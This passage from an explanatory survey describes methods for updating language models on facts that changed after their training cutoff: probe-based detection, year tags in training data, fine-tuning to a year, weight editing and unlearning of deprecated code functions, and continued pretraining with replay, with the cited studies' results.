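
Another test gave pairs of models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score at least 97.5% of the time, which suggests that the signal depends on what each model has learned. But some pairs shared up to 985 questions, and the held-out fifth of the data contains only about 700, so the comparison may have included facts the researchers had used to train the probes.

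In a simulation, software checked the 20% of answers with the highest probe scores and caught 63% of the outdated ones. Checking 20% of answers at random would catch 20% of the outdated ones, and the simple formula, which uses a list of how often posts change hands, caught 49%. The formula thus gives about two thirds of the probe's gain over random checking without access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. The simulation supplied the right answer whenever it checked, so it didn't test the later steps of retrieval. The largest model had 9 billion weights.

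*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) had less success with a related problem, in which a model has learned both the old and the new fact but tends to give the old one. Its detector did little better than guessing on subjects that were not in its training data. The two results are compatible because a fact that changed after the cutoff is different from one that the model has learned in two versions. When the model had learned both versions, putting a date before the question produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of cases. A developer can add the date to every question, which makes a detector less necessary.

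### Training a model to use its newest knowledge

Developers can also attach dates during training. Without dates, a model trained on some text that says LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and some that says he plays for the Lakers tends to split its confidence between the two teams. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put the year in front of each piece of news, as in "year: 2014". They trained a model with 737 million weights on news from 2010 to 2018, once with the years and once without, and tested both versions on filling in facts such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club in a given year.

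They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding the years raised the score from 28.1 to 29.6 for 2010 to 2018, and from 19.8 to 22.2 for 2019 and 2020, which came after the news the model was trained on. These gains are much smaller than in the idealized example of dated documents. News articles already contain many clues to their date, so an explicit year would add less information.

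Labelling the training text with its year let a model later learn from new articles in about a thirtieth of the training steps that retraining would need, without getting worse on older facts. Dhingra and colleagues argue that the year keeps new text separate from old, so the model doesn't have to overwrite an old fact to learn a new one.

Fine-tuning can achieve something similar in a finished model. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The largest Llama 2 model had training data up to September 2022, but its answers fitted the facts of 2019 best. They tried to move it to 2022 in three ways:

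| Method | F1 against answers for 2022 | F1 against the best-fitting year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Year and five examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers for 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the newest answer the model knew | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The fine-tuning used 5,000 questions, and the test questions came from other Wikipedia pages, so the model couldn't have copied the answers. The last column hardly changes, which means the model gave about as many answers that had been true at some time as it did before fine-tuning. It had mostly switched to newer answers that it already knew, so this kind of fine-tuning can't supply anything that happened after September 2022.

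The prompt did almost as well as fine-tuning, without any training. Its drawback is that the examples take up room in every request.

### Editing deprecated functions

Deprecated functions are a hard test of weight editing because the edited model has to use the new function in programs that look nothing like the edited example. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tried ten editing methods on three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. Four of these methods come from work on facts with a clear subject and object, such as "the US president is Trump". They locate where the network stores such a fact and change it there. Models edited with any of these four methods produced the new function at most 10% of the time, even on the prompt used for the edit.

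The best results came from the team's own method, AdaLoRA-L. It measures how much each layer matters for the new function's name, then trains small additions to all layers except those that matter for every function, since these probably hold general knowledge. An edit takes about four seconds. The table compares AdaLoRA-L with an earlier method from Wang and colleagues that doesn't change the model's weights. In that method, software looks for old names in the finished output, swaps in the new one and has the model continue from there.

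| Test | Before | After editing | Replacing names in the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New function in the edited code | 1–3% | 98–99% | 98% |
| New function in other code | 1–3% | 74–84% | 97–98% |
| Same function as before in unrelated code | 86–99% | 80–88% | 86–99% |

Lin and colleagues prefer editing because replacement delays the output, and because the right name is of little use with the wrong parameters. The delay is a drawback for a programmer who wants suggestions while typing, but the argument about parameters is weaker. In other code, which is closest to what users need, the edited models matched the whole correct line in 10% to 21% of cases, and replacement did so in 14% to 23%. Replacement, which uses a list of names outside the model, therefore did at least as well, and it didn't disturb unrelated code.

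Editing does far more damage in bulk. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), Liu, He and colleagues, three of whom helped develop AdaLoRA-L, applied the method to thousands of examples. The edited models hardly ever wrote old functions and usually wrote the new ones, but their scores on the HumanEval programming test fell by 90% on average, and one model could no longer solve any of the problems.

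### Unlearning without a fixed replacement

Liu and colleagues argue that editing aims at the wrong target, because code can usually continue in several ways. A program that checks whether an object has reached its goal can compute a distance with the old function or the new one, or compare the coordinates directly. Unlearning only trains the model to avoid the old function. Of the eight methods they compared, the best overall minimizes

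$$L(\text{examples to keep}) - L(\text{examples to forget}),$$

where L is the prediction loss. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the old function, while the first term protects the other code it used to write. The percentages show the change on prompts for which the original model sometimes wrote the old function.

| Model | Old function | New function | HumanEval | HumanEval after AdaLoRA-L |
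| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 33.5% → 5.4% | 19.6% → 35.3% | 51.8% → 51.2% | 4.3% |
| StarCoder2 | 28.3% → 3.8% | 13.6% → 15.0% | 31.7% → 31.1% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 30.2% → 2.0% | 16.2% → 19.6% | 57.3% → 57.9% | 0% |

The training took about eight hours on average and worked less well for functions deprecated after the model's cutoff, the case that matters most for a deployed model. StarCoder2 still wrote these functions 16.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for functions already deprecated at the cutoff. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12.2% and 1.7%. The researchers suggest that the functions deprecated later were still correct in all of the model's original training text, so the new training has to overcome a stronger tendency to use them. This makes sense, but the later group contained only three functions for one model and seven for the other.

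Training a model to avoid an old function doesn't necessarily make it use the new one. In *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026) applied another unlearning method to StarCoder2, and the share of completions using the old function fell from 57.4% to 11.7%. The share using the replacement rose only from 7.2% to 18.6%, while the share using neither doubled to 69.7%. They then added a second training goal that rewards the model for giving the replacement a higher probability than the old function. This raised the replacement's share to 51.6% and cut the old function's to 4.2%, but it also lowered HumanEval scores by one to three points across four models.

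Tran and colleagues count a completion as a mismatch if it contains neither function. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, some of those completions may be good code, and running the finished programs would show how many.

### Do the consequences of an edited fact change too?

*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* summarizes earlier studies that found edited facts often fail to carry over to questions that take several steps. For example, after an edit that makes Andy Burnham the prime minister, a model might still give Keir Starmer's constituency when asked which one the prime minister represents. The model learned many of the fact's consequences from separate sentences, and the edit doesn't change those consequences directly. The edits that changed a model's stated year but not its verb tenses are a clear example of the same problem.

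Retrieval has an advantage here because a model can reason from a new fact while the fact is in its context, but the model still has to recognize what follows from that fact. The people in *BlindToChange* were unsuitable because of a consequence of their death or departure, and many models did not check.

### Continued pretraining and forgetting

The most thorough way to update a model without starting again is to resume pretraining on new text. This can teach the model facts, words and styles it has never seen, but it can also make the model worse on older text. Training on new text changes the same weights that encode the old, and the loss measures only performance on the new text. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old documents into the new training data.

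Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated eleven years of updates in *TiC-LM*. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on web text from May 2013, then updated it with 113 later crawls, one at a time, up to July 2024. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years. The table shows how far the average perplexity was above or below that of a model trained on all the months together.

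| Method | Text older than the model | Text from the latest month | Text from later months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updates with new text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Updates with half old text and gradually smaller changes to the weights | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| New models from scratch | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Replay removed almost all the forgetting and made the model only slightly worse on the latest month. The updated model also beat new models trained every two years on the latest month, because those models were usually out of date. All the methods did about equally badly on text newer than the training data.

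The updates used 2.6 times less computation than the seven new models combined, which helps developers who want a current model all the time. A developer who needs only one current model would save no computation, because the updated model was trained on 440 billion tokens over the whole period, twice as many as the newest of the models trained from scratch. With the same number of tokens, the updated model was still slightly worse.

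No single mix of old and new text suited every subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a library with origins in 1995, because much of the useful text about them is old, but it hurt with PyTorch, which dates from 2016. On PyTorch documentation from the time of each update, models trained on the mix in the table had a perplexity about 7% above the reference, while models updated with only new text matched it. Replay protects old knowledge whether or not it is still true, so it can restore the dominance of old patterns that the update was meant to reduce. Li and colleagues suggest varying the share of old text, or adding dates to the documents as Dhingra's team did.

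Their experiments cover only pretraining. A company that updated a commercial model this way would probably have to repeat at least part of the post-training and the safety tests, and would then have done much of the work of a new release.

### Cost, speed and what stays the same

The times and amounts below come from experiments on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

| Method | Cost | Speed | What it leaves unchanged |
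| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | A search and extra text for each question | As soon as a page is online | The weights, and every outdated fact that the model doesn't look up |
| Date in the prompt | A few words for each question | Immediate | Facts missing from the training data |
| Fine-tuning to a year | 5,000 questions with answers | One short training run | Facts missing from the training data |
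| Editing | A small change to the weights for each fact | About 4 seconds for each edit | Often the consequences of the fact |
| Unlearning | Thousands of examples | About 8 hours | Ignorance of the replacement, unless the training includes it |
| Continued pretraining | About 3 billion tokens a month | One training run a month | Old patterns that replay keeps in the mix |

For news, retrieval is the only one of these methods that is both fast and broad. A company could combine it with the others, for example by training a model to search more readily and keeping a list of deprecated functions outside the model.

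### Do released models change their weights?

Anthropic doesn't seem to update its models' weights with news after release, since it gives a single end date for each model's training data and supplies some later news through the system prompt. Developers do sometimes continue pretraining before a release, as in OLMo 2's second stage.

Outsiders cannot easily rule out that some widely used products are being updated, because a company can change the model without changing its name. They could test for this by repeating Pęzik and colleagues' news questions every month with search turned off. If the date at which the score drops kept moving forward, the company would be updating the weights, replacing the model or adding news to the system prompt. Asking the questions through a programming interface without that prompt would help to rule out the last possibility.
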